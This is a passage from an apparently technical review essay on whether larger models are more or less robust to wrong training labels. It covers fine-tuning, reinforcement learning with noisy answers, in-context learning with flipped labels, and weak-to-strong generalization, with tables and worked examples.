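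The experimenters found direct evidence of this instability on sentiment when they repeated Llama-2's training at 40% noise with three more random seeds. The new runs scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, while clean training with the same seeds gave 94.0% to 94.5%. The lowest score is far below chance, so that model had probably stopped giving either of the two labels reliably, or had learned to swap them. Together with the 85.1% in the table, the four runs average 72.9% (standard error about 15 points), which is below GPT-2's single score of 75.5%. Llama-2's apparent robustness on sentiment therefore depends on which seed went into the table.

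Accuracy also depends on which labels are flipped. In a separate check on GPT-2, the experimenters flipped 40% of the sentiment labels, choosing either random examples or those with the most influence on the model. Accuracy was 82.3% with random flips and 75.5% with influential ones. The 75.5% figure matches the main results, which suggests that they also use influential examples. With random flips, GPT-2's accuracy would have dropped by 9.0 points, the same as Llama-2's in the table, though random flips might have harmed Llama-2 less too.

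The three models were also trained differently. The experimenters trained all of GPT-2's weights but used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, for the other two. To rule out an effect of this difference, they trained GPT-2 with LoRA on sentiment at 40% noise and got 73.9%, compared with 75.5% for full fine-tuning. They took this as confirmation that the training method does not confound their results. But they checked only the smallest model on one task, and they cite Kim et al. (2024), who found LoRA and similar methods generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%.

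The number of training epochs differed even more. On translation, training ran for 30 epochs for GPT-2, 10 for Llama-2 and 3 for Qwen2, so GPT-2 was trained on each wrong translation ten times as often as Qwen2. On sentiment, the LoRA rank was 8 for Qwen2 and 32 for Llama-2. If a low rank protects against wrong labels, as Steele argues, Qwen2 should have lost fewer points than Llama-2, but it lost four times as many. Rank cannot explain that gap, though differences in model family, learning rate or seed still could.

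### Sizes within one family

Comparing sizes within a family removes many of these differences. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, did this for four families of small open models:

- Gemma 3, with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters
- Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion
- Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion
- SmolLM2, with 360 million and 1.7 billion

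The researchers took versions of the models already trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on 11,265 pairs of instructions and answers, after corrupting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. Irrelevant answers came from a different question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote the counterfactual answers to fit the form of the instruction but contradict its content. A related model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 2,018 test questions.

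Averaged over all models, accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the share of irrelevant answers in the training data rose to 100%. Only models trained entirely on irrelevant answers gave them nearly every time. This is expected if random errors largely cancel out.

The models learned counterfactual answers much faster. Many already contradicted the facts when only a quarter of the training answers did so, and accuracy fell to about 25% at high shares of counterfactual answers. In the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the counterfactual pattern more closely. Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model before fine-tuning, lost the most accuracy. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse" and conclude that better models are also better at learning wrong answers.

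Larger models may lose more accuracy partly because they start with higher accuracy. The three Gemma 3 models began at 42.1%, 79.2% and 94.2%. If all three had ended at 25%, they would have lost 17, 54 and 69 points, and the largest would look the most fragile. Scaria and colleagues also compare each corrupted model with the released version instead of one fine-tuned on the clean answers, so the loss includes any effect of the fine-tuning itself. Small models had the most to gain from clean training, which would make their losses to noise look too small.

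Larger models' closer adherence to the counterfactual answers is harder to discount, since it does not depend on starting accuracy. A natural explanation is that these answers all follow one rule, contradicting the right answer, and larger models are better at finding and applying rules. Following this rule reliably also requires knowing the right answer. Larger models could therefore do it better without being less resistant to mistakes in general. The result is evidence about errors with a consistent pattern, not scattered ones.

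Scaria and colleagues also corrupted the form of the answers while leaving their content correct. In these tests, the stage of training could matter far more than size. When a quarter of the training answers had their characters in reverse order, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 47.0% in its original version and 0.25% in its instruction-tuned version. The effect of size also differed between model families. With reversed word order, Qwen2.5 improved steadily from 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 3 billion, but the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did worse than the 270-million one.

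### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, using problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program compares each final answer with the recorded one, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. A label is wrong when the recorded answer is wrong.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that when a model is trained with rewards, a wrong label can mislead it only if the model sometimes produces that answer. In the usual method, each solution's influence is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions reach the wrong recorded answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then pushes those two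 solutions up with a weight of 1.73 and all the others, including any correct ones, down with a weight of 0.58. Yang and colleagues call such a label active. They call a label inactive if no solution reaches the recorded answer, in which case every reward is zero and the problem has no effect on training. In ordinary fine-tuning, every wrong label affects the model, however implausible the label is.

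This suggests another way model size could affect robustness to label noise. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer of the wrong answers in a fixed dataset would be active for it. The experiment does not test this, because it builds the active labels from each model's own wrong answers during training.

They trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 800 maths problems. Both sizes had runs with half of the recorded answers wrong. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and on three benchmarks from other fields:

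| Test and model | Before training | 50% inactive | 50% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 billion | 24.8% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| Maths, 8 billion | 29.5% | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| Other fields, 4 billion | 27.7% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| Other fields, 8 billion | 29.8% | 54.8% | 46.4% |

On maths, the larger model did better under both kinds of noise. It even beat the scores the smaller model got with only 10% of the answers wrong, which were 44.5% for inactive labels and 38.2% for active ones. In the other fields, the larger model started 2 points ahead and finished 2 to 3 points behind. Neither model was run with clean labels, so nobody can calculate an accuracy drop from these figures.

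Yang and colleagues tested a repair method that offers a rough substitute for the missing clean run. When a model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and grows more common, the method replaces the recorded answer with it. With inactive labels, the repair raised the smaller model's maths average from 36.1% to 44.9%, about what it scored with 10% noise, but raised the larger model's only from 46.8% to 47.1%. The larger model may have gained so little because the inactive labels had barely lowered its score. With active labels, the two models scored about the same after the repair, at 41.9% and 41.7%, which left the larger model well below the 47.1% it reached with inactive labels. Yang and colleagues varied the method's settings only on the smaller model, so the method may also work less well on the larger one.

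Their theory leaves room for an effect of size without predicting one. Early in training, accuracy rose on correctly and wrongly labelled problems alike, much as in early learning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem helps with others. They prove that under certain assumptions correct answers keep gaining on active wrong ones as long as the noise rate is below

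$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n},$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the pushes from correct and wrong labels, and $\gamma$ measures how much a push on one problem helps on another. If the pushes are equally strong, a model with $\gamma = 1$ tolerates up to 50% wrong answers and one with $\gamma = 0.5$ up to 33%. Larger models might have a higher $\gamma$ because they share more between problems, but Yang and colleagues checked their assumptions only on the 4-billion-parameter model.

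Gains also differed between models of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, gained 3.3 points on maths with active labels, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 11.0.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answers lower accuracy in this kind of training, although earlier reports had suggested they hardly matter. In one of the earlier experiments, the supposedly all-wrong answers included many correct ones, often because a problem had more than one valid answer. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with clean answers, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.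 The loss was 1.5% at 10% noise and grew steadily with the share of wrong answers.

These wrong answers were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, so they were active labels for it. The model earned 149% more reward on average from them than from the correct answers. A larger model would presumably have made fewer of these mistakes and earned less reward for them, but Zhu and Kang trained only this one model on the maths problems.

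Of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, 372 contained human errors, which Zhu and Kang corrected by hand. Five base models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The models in the study ranged up to DeepSeek-V3.1, which has several hundred billion parameters. Every model in the query experiment lost accuracy, so label errors evidently can hurt even a very large model. The results can't establish a trend with size, however, because the five models came from different families.

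Developers also train models on preference data, in which an annotator marks the better of two answers. A wrong label swaps the two answers, so it is a flip between two classes. None of the studies here tests how model size affects the harm from swapped preferences.

### How much the language results can support

The language results moderately support the claim that larger models score higher after noisy training. Larger Llama-2 models did so on all three tasks, and the larger Qwen3 did so on maths under both kinds of wrong answer, but not in other fields. Much of this advantage also existed without noise, since larger models usually score higher on clean data too.

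The evidence that larger models lose less accuracy is weak. The loss shrinks steadily with size only in translation, where the smallest model could barely do the task and trained for ten times as many epochs as the next one. The opposite claim, that larger models lose more, rests mainly on answers that were all wrong in the same way. Neither of the two studies that vary size within a model family includes a clean fine-tuning run at each size, and a follow-up should add those runs first.

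Differences between models of similar size are also large enough to hide a moderate effect of scale. At 40% noise, Qwen2 lost four times as many points on sentiment as the slightly smaller model that Khan and Misri trained. Their model chose among more classes and processed text with a different kind of network. Its four clean runs on the full dataset all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. Llama-2's clean runs were nearly as consistent, but its noisy runs were up to 68 points apart, so repeating only the clean runs would make the results look more precise than they are.

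## Wrong labels in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from its prompt, without fine-tuning, which is called in-context learning. The user writes a few labelled examples, such as "Amazing film" marked positive and "Waste of time" marked negative, then adds an unlabelled review, and the model continues the text with a label. The model's weights stay the same, so the model cannot memorize a wrong label in them, and learning rate, stopping time and adapter rank no longer affect the comparison. Any harm from a wrong label then depends on how far the model follows the labels in the prompt when they contradict its prior, which is what it learned about the task in pretraining.

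### Larger models follow reversed labels

The best-known result comes from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They used six two-class tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 16 examples per class in each prompt, and flipped between 0% and 100% of the prompt's labels. The test labels stayed correct, so a model that relied on its prior would maintain its accuracy, while one that fully adopted the reversed rule would fall from, say, 80% accuracy to 20%.

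The models came from five families. GPT-3 ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and PaLM from 8 billion to 540 billion. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so Jerry Wei and colleagues assumed their order by size.

The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels grew, while some large models fell well below chance. InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. It would get that score if it reversed its own answer on about 84% of the questions and kept it on the rest. PaLM fell as low as 31%. No GPT-3 model, including the largest, fell below chance, so parameter count alone did not determine the outcome. PaLM gives the cleanest evidence about size because its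 three versions share their training data and procedure.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that large models follow flipped labels because they are better at working out a rule from examples, not necessarily because their priors are weaker.

Instruction tuning made models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. No Flan-PaLM model's accuracy on the original labels fell below chance, as it would if the model had followed the flipped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels, and they then followed flipped labels much better at every size. Comparing a small base model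 with a large instruction-tuned one could therefore hide the effect of size entirely.

### Tests on newer models

Random labels resemble the symmetric noise of the earlier sections more closely than reversed labels do. A 2022 study by Min and others found that random labels barely hurt in-context learning. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) later reported that sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with model size from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, though it levelled off after 6 billion parameters.

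Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test on LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon models with as many examples as fitted in the prompt. They measured the log-likelihood of the correct label, which changes even when the top answer does not. On film reviews, random labels lowered it by 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and by 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter version. A drop of 0.51 means the probability of the correct label typically fell by about 40%.

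They conclude that larger models react more to random labels, but much of the Llama-2 evidence comes from tasks that the smaller models could hardly do. On a textual entailment task, random labels lowered accuracy by 0.22 at 70 billion parameters and by 0.03 at 7 billion, but the small models had little accuracy to lose. On financial news, which both sizes handled, accuracy fell by 0.57 for each. The trend is clearer for Falcon, where the 40-billion-parameter base model lost more accuracy than the 7-billion one on all five of the easier tasks.

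Even the larger models did not fully follow reversed labels. Kossen and colleagues found that performance on the reversed rule stopped improving as they added examples, and that telling the model about the reversal in the prompt helped only partly. Fine-tuning does better, at least on one task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), where "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings.

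*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt. It concludes that models of this size cannot learn a reversed rule and that size makes no difference. This conclusion rests on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

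His accuracy figures are more informative. Three of the models are instruction-tuned members of the Gemma 3 family. Here are their scores with eight correctly labelled examples and with eight reversed ones. The last row averages the drops on all eight tasks:

| Task | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 84.2% → 66.9% | 90.7% → 81.6% | 93.1% → 63.0% |
| News topics | 77.7% → 68.4% | 85.0% → 66.2% | 86.7% → 46.9% |
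| Hate speech | 73.0% → 35.9% | 69.1% → 57.3% | 75.1% → 43.1% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 65.7% → 49.5% | 72.5% → 59.3% | 78.0% → 72.2% |
| Average drop, eight tasks | 15.4 points | 12.1 points | 24.8 points |

The largest model lost the most accuracy on six of the eight tasks, as the 2023 result would predict, but the 4-billion model lost less on average than the 1-billion one. On film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.9% to 37.4%, well below chance, while its instruction-tuned version fell only to 47.4%. A newer model of moderate size can therefore do with eight examples something close to what PaLM did with 32, so the size at which models start to follow reversed labels evidently isn't fixed.

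Accuracy can also collapse when every example in a prompt has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, labeled all eight examples with one word, such as "cat", and then asked about descriptions of dogs. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 12% of these questions correctly. Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models, measured as the drop in accuracy from a prompt with balanced labels. But nearly every model fell to about zero, so the drop mostly reflects each model's accuracy with balanced labels, which was 51% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 86% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

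Liu also checked which answer each layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model would give. The middle layers almost always favoured "dog", but the last few replaced it with "cat". A model can therefore hold the right answer internally and still output the prompt's label, much as the modular-arithmetic networks kept the correct rule despite having memorized errors.

### A result in the other direction

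*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a test of 21 pretrained models in which up to half of the labels in the prompt were flipped. Among models that scored at least 70% with correct labels, those with greater capacity tolerated a larger share of flips. Models below 70% tolerated almost none. Parameter count predicted tolerance poorly, and a 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers tolerated a slightly larger share than a 7-billion-parameter model with 28. The estimated limits for these two models, 0.60 and 0.57, are above the largest share of flips in the experiment, so they cannot be direct measurements. With four examples in the prompt, the experimenters could flip only zero, one or two labels.

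Differences in the amount of noise tested may explain part of the disagreement. When fewer than half of the labels in a prompt are wrong, most examples still support the true rule, and a model that learns well from examples should find it. When more than half are wrong, the same model should learn the reversed rule. The largest drops in accuracy that Jerry Wei and colleagues report come from prompts in which every label was wrong.

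This cannot be the whole explanation, because *DemoShapley* (2024) flipped only 10% of the labels in pools of 100 examples and also reports that larger models were more sensitive to the wrong labels. But it measures sensitivity by how low the mislabelled examples rank when an algorithm scores each example's effect on the model's answers. A mislabelled example can rank low without reducing accuracy much.

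### Why larger models might pick up more noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory based on a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, pretrained on many regression tasks. In each task, the label is a weighted sum of the input's features, and the model must infer the weights from examples in the prompt. The theory represents model size by the rank $r$ of the attention matrix, which limits how many feature directions the model can use.

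They prove that the best model of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Suppose the true pattern has a total variance of 1, of which a share $S$ lies in those $r$ directions and a share $U = 1 - S$ lies outside them. If the pretraining prompts were long, the average squared error on a new prompt of $M$ examples, with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, is approximately

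$$U + \frac{1}{M}\big[(r+1)S + rU + r\sigma^2\big].$$

The first term is the part of the pattern that the model cannot capture, and it shrinks as $r$ grows. The last term, $r\sigma^2/M$, is the error that label noise adds, and it grows in proportion to $r$. For example, with a prompt of 64 examples, a small model might have $r = 4$ and capture 90% of the pattern, while a large one has $r = 8$ and captures all of it. With correct labels, the large model has the lower error, 0.14 against 0.18. With label noise of variance 1, the small model has the lower error, 0.24 against 0.27.

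In a second setting, the label depends on whether two hidden features agree, and model size is the number of attention heads. A small model learns only the tasks that depend on the most important features, while a large one also learns the rarer tasks. When the important features are enough to solve the test task, the extra heads add only noise. With two important features out of eight, the large model takes in twice as much noise as the small one.

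Shi and colleagues add that the gap in robustness arises only when both the pretraining data and the prompt are noisy. They argue this in their discussion, not as a theorem, but the regression formula makes it plausible. If the pretraining inputs never varied in the extra directions, the large model would learn to give those directions no weight and be exactly as robust as the small one. "Noise" in pretraining here means features irrelevant to the task, and web text is bound to contain some.

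The theory has two gaps. Rank and head count only roughly represent the size of a real language model, because larger models also have more layers and training data. The theoretical pretraining also uses only correct labels, so nothing in it teaches the model to be cautious about labels. Similarly, in the final-ascent theory of Xue and colleagues, a wider network did worse because the ridge penalty was fixed instead of adjusted to its width.

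Shi and colleagues tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with 16 examples per prompt and again found that flipped labels hurt the larger ones more. They also inserted irrelevant sentences and found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended to them while the 13-billion version mostly did not, though this doesn't show that the larger model was misled by them. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which compares Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, irrelevant context hurt larger models' performance less, with little further improvement above 8 billion. Those distractors were not wrong labels, but the result counts against the broader claim that larger models are more easily distracted.

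### Small transformers trained on noisy labels

Training can teach a model to expect noisy labels. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on linear regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and random noise added to the numerical labels. The transformers ranged from three to 12 layers.

Models trained on noisy labels did better on prompts whose noise had a standard deviation above 0.5, and larger models gained more. On clean prompts, the two larger sizes did about as well after training on heavy noise as after training on clean labels, but the tiny model did notably worse. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from noisy labels needs capacity.

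This need not contradict the theory. Shi and colleagues train on correct labels and test on noisy ones, which penalizes a model for using more features. In the experiment, the model sees noise during training, and a larger model has more capacity to learn to discount it. However, the three transformers are tiny for language models, and adding noise to a numeric label is different from flipping a class.

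A large enough transformer can reproduce the wrong labels in its prompt and still classify new inputs correctly, which is benign overfitting without any change to the weights. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on artificial classification tasks were given prompts with 40% of the labels flipped. They repeated the labels as given, including the wrong ones, and still classified new inputs perfectly in nearly every configuration.

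### Mistakes or instructions

Whether a model should follow flipped labels depends on why they are there. If they are annotation errors, text-davinci-002's 22.5% accuracy is very poor, but if the user deliberately redefined the labels, the same answers are 77.5% correct. Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat wrong labels as annotation mistakes and propose a method for resisting them, while the symbol-tuning experiments score models against the flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses both standards, treating the original answer as correct when the labels are random and the new one as correct when they are consistently reversed.

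The share of labels that contradict the truth is a good clue to whether they are errors or a deliberate reversal. Suppose a reader knows the true answers, believes that annotators err 10% of the time, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the user reversed the labels on purpose. Each contradictory label makes deliberate reversal nine times as likely relative to error, and each correct label divides that ratio by nine. With eight examples, the probability of reversal is 1% if four labels are contradictory, 45% if five are, and 99% if six are. The ideal response is therefore to ignore a minority of wrong labels but switch abruptly to the reversed labeling once they are a clear majority.

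By this standard, a fall in accuracy when every label is flipped is weak evidence about robustness to mistakes, and may even be a sign of competence. Accuracy when fewer than half of the labels are wrong is a better measure, and the evidence is mixed on whether larger models do better on it. Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to examples near the question, so the position of the wrong labels also matters. Developers who prompt a strong model with a weaker model's labels don't intend the errors as instructions, but the model may treat errors that follow a consistent rule as instructions.

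## Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a pattern

Whether errors are random or follow a pattern also matters when a model trains on wrong labels. A network has to fit random errors one by one, because seeing one doesn't help it predict the next. If the errors follow a pattern, the network can learn the pattern like any other rule and apply it to new examples. If larger models learn rules faster, they could resist random errors better than small models but patterned errors worse. Researchers who tested different kinds of error would then reach opposite conclusions about the effect of size.

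### Two label sets with the same error rate

Suppose a developer has 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and 40% of each half are long. One annotator judges every review correctly but presses the wrong key 20% of the time. Another labels the short reviews correctly and marks every long one negative without reading it. Each makes 2,000 mistakes:

| Kind of review | Number | Marked positive with random flips | Marked positive when long means negative |
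|---|---|---|---|
| Short, positive | 3,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Short, negative | 3,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Long, positive | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Long, negative | 2,000 | 400 | 0 |

A perfect learner would learn to predict the more common label for each kind of review. After training on the random flips, it would get the sentiment of every new review right, although it would agree with only 80% of the first annotator's new labels. After training on the second set, it would mark every long review negative, so it would agree with all of the second annotator's new labels but get the sentiment of only 80% of new reviews right.

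More labels from the second annotator would not help, and a validation set labeled by the same annotator would mislead the developer. A model that judged every review correctly would score 80% on it, and a model that had learned the annotator's habit would score 100%.

Stopping training early may not help much either, because the wrong labels on long reviews, unlike random errors, all push the weights in the same direction. A network could therefore learn the annotator's habit as early as it learns sentiment.

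### Errors that a student can imitate

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested both extremes with linear readouts in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the readouts on SciQ, a set of science questions, using only the first $k$ features from a frozen mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. A readout with more features can copy one with fewer exactly by giving the extra features no weight, so a larger student readout could imitate every mistake of a smaller supervisor.

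They trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and had them label another 13,000, on which they trained the students. They compared three sets of labels:

- **Errors the student could imitate.** With the supervisors' own labels, students did little better than their supervisors on the test. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the mistakes.
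- **Errors the student could not imitate.** Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. The students' test accuracy was much higher than that of the labels.
- **A mixture.** They added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features did about as well as that supervisor had done before the flips. It had filtered out the flips but not the supervisor's mistakes.

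Burns and colleagues plot these results without listing the figures, but the ideal case is easy to calculate. Suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time and, in the mixture, someone flips 20% of its labels at random. A perfect learner of each label set would get these results on new questions:

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student | Agreement with all labels | Share of wrong labels reproduced |
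|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Random flips | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Both | 65% | 75% | 80% | 57% |

In the experiment, even real students that could copy their supervisor perfectly agreed with it less than 100% of the time, probably because they had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

The number of features is only a rough substitute for model size. Every readout used the same frozen model, so a student always had the features behind its supervisor's mistakes. A larger pretrained model has different features from a smaller one, and the smaller one's mistakes may be harder for it to copy.

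### Different errors at the same rate

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on several label sets with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model. They made the others by flipping correct labels at random, on the longest or shortest examples, or on the examples where a strong model was least confident or most confidently right. How well the fine-tuned models generalized varied greatly depending on the label set.

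The type of error also affected when students began to learn the errors. With a weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn them. They learned the errors much sooner when the flipped labels were on the longest examples, which is similar to the film-review case. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training.

In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues included the weak model's answer in every question, so a student could imitate the weak model by copying. On average, students then closed only 0.2% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% when the questions didn't include the weak model's answer.

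Other experiments also find that errors made by a model do more harm than random ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models working with numbers of up to 19 digits still performed well when random answers replaced up to 80% of the labels. Labels the models had generated themselves did more harm than randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. *LlamBERT* (2024) reports that RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned to classify reviews, was robust to random mislabelling but lost more accuracy when the errors came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model.

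### What a larger student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why the same errors can harm one student more than another. Their main case is a student that fits a fixed set of features to unlimited weak labels by minimizing squared error. Its own average squared error is then

$$A + I,$$

where $A$ is the error it would still make with correct labels, because its features cannot express the whole truth, and $I$ is the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error.

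In the film-review example, with positive coded as +1 and negative as −1, a small student that can detect only sentiment has to give all positive reviews the same score. The second annotator marked 60% of them positive and 40% negative, so that score is 0.2, and negative reviews get −1. Both scores have the right sign, so the student classifies every review correctly, with an average squared error of 0.32 against the true labels. A larger student that also detects length gives long positive reviews −1, so it gets 20% of reviews wrong and its average squared error is 0.8. With the random flips, both students give positive reviews 0.6 and negative reviews −0.6, and classify everything correctly.

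The larger student does worse here because its extra feature captures only the annotator's error. If the extra feature detected sarcasm instead, it might capture more of the true function and reduce $A$. In general, adding features lowers $A$ by the amount of the true function they capture and raises $I$ by the amount of the supervisor's error they capture. A larger student does better when $A$ falls by more than $I$ rises, so the same increase in size can help under one supervisor and hurt under another.

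Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the supervisors' largest errors lie among the functions the student can represent. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can, in general, reveal which situation holds, so some clean labels are necessary.

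These results assume a linear student, and the simple formula also assumes unlimited weak labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the case where weak labels are limited. In their linear regression model, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little of the truth, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's errors.

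They also analyse a student with more random features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student width, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out, and increasing the other only reduces estimation noise. So when labels are scarcer, widening the student should not make it copy more of the supervisor's mistakes. This could be one reason why experiments on small datasets show less harm from size than expected from the argument about learning rules.

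### Do larger models learn the patterns faster?

Studies of patterns deliberately planted in training data give mixed results. Wan and others (2023) found larger models more affected in one experiment and the largest least affected in another. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied 24 open models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* and found that susceptibility grew with size in most model families but fell with size in Gemma 2.

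Scaria and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models also followed consistently false answers more closely than smaller ones did. But the trend can reverse when a smaller model supplies the labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity and training without early stopping.

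Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that a larger student is more likely to know the right answer and so to disagree with a wrong label.

The effect of model size probably depends on the pattern in the errors. If the errors depend on a review's length, extra size should matter little, because a model of almost any size can detect length. If the labels consistently contradict the right answer, a model has to know that answer to learn the pattern, and larger models are more likely to know it. If the labels come from a weak model, its mistakes may come from gaps in its features that a larger model does not share. "Systematic error" covers all of these cases, so a finding about one may not apply to the others.

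### Human and instance-dependent errors

Label errors that depend on the example are often partly predictable, because annotators tend to confuse the same kinds of hard case. No recent study seems to vary the size of a single model design under this kind of noise, so the evidence about the effect of size is indirect.

*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tests a classifier on small medical images. The classifier's last stage, based on a quantum circuit, can express only a limited range of functions. With 30% or more symmetric noise, the classifier beat three rival methods on all six datasets. With 20% instance-dependent noise, a different rival beat it on all four datasets tested, by 3.9 to 7.7 points. According to the paper, instance-dependent errors fall on ambiguous images and partly follow the real boundaries between classes, so even a restricted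 classifier can learn some of them. This fits the idea that limiting a model's capacity protects it more against random errors than against patterned ones. But the rivals differed between the two tests, and the paper does not compare model sizes.

Two recent benchmarks also keep model size fixed. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created label errors by having a pool of models label degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Heavy pixel noise often led the models to answer "frog", and blur led them to answer "cat". At a noise rate of about 11%, networks given ordinary training on the original images with these labels scored 84.0% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4% for labels simulated by the method of Gu and colleagues. At about 19%, they scored 78.2% to 80.4%, compared with 79.1%. Islam and colleagues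 conclude that the structure of the errors matters as well as the rate, but at these rates the two ways of making instance-dependent errors led to similar accuracy.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compares training methods on a ResNet-50. The best methods differed for symmetric, instance-dependent and real-world noise. The type of noise could also change which model size works best.

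An older study of aerial and satellite images does compare several networks under human label errors. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) reports how much accuracy each network lost for every point by which the annotators' accuracy fell. I give approximate parameter counts for the standard versions:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy lost per point of label accuracy |
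|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 0.42 points |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 0.46 points |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 0.56 points |

The loss in accuracy rises with the number of parameters, but the differences are small and the three networks have different designs. All three lost less accuracy than the annotators did, so they corrected some of the human errors.

Language models can learn human errors almost completely. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base to tag parts of speech in tweets that both experts and crowd workers had labelled. Random and class-dependent errors in up to 20% of the labels barely lowered its accuracy on the experts' labels, but human errors lowered it steadily as the noise rate rose.

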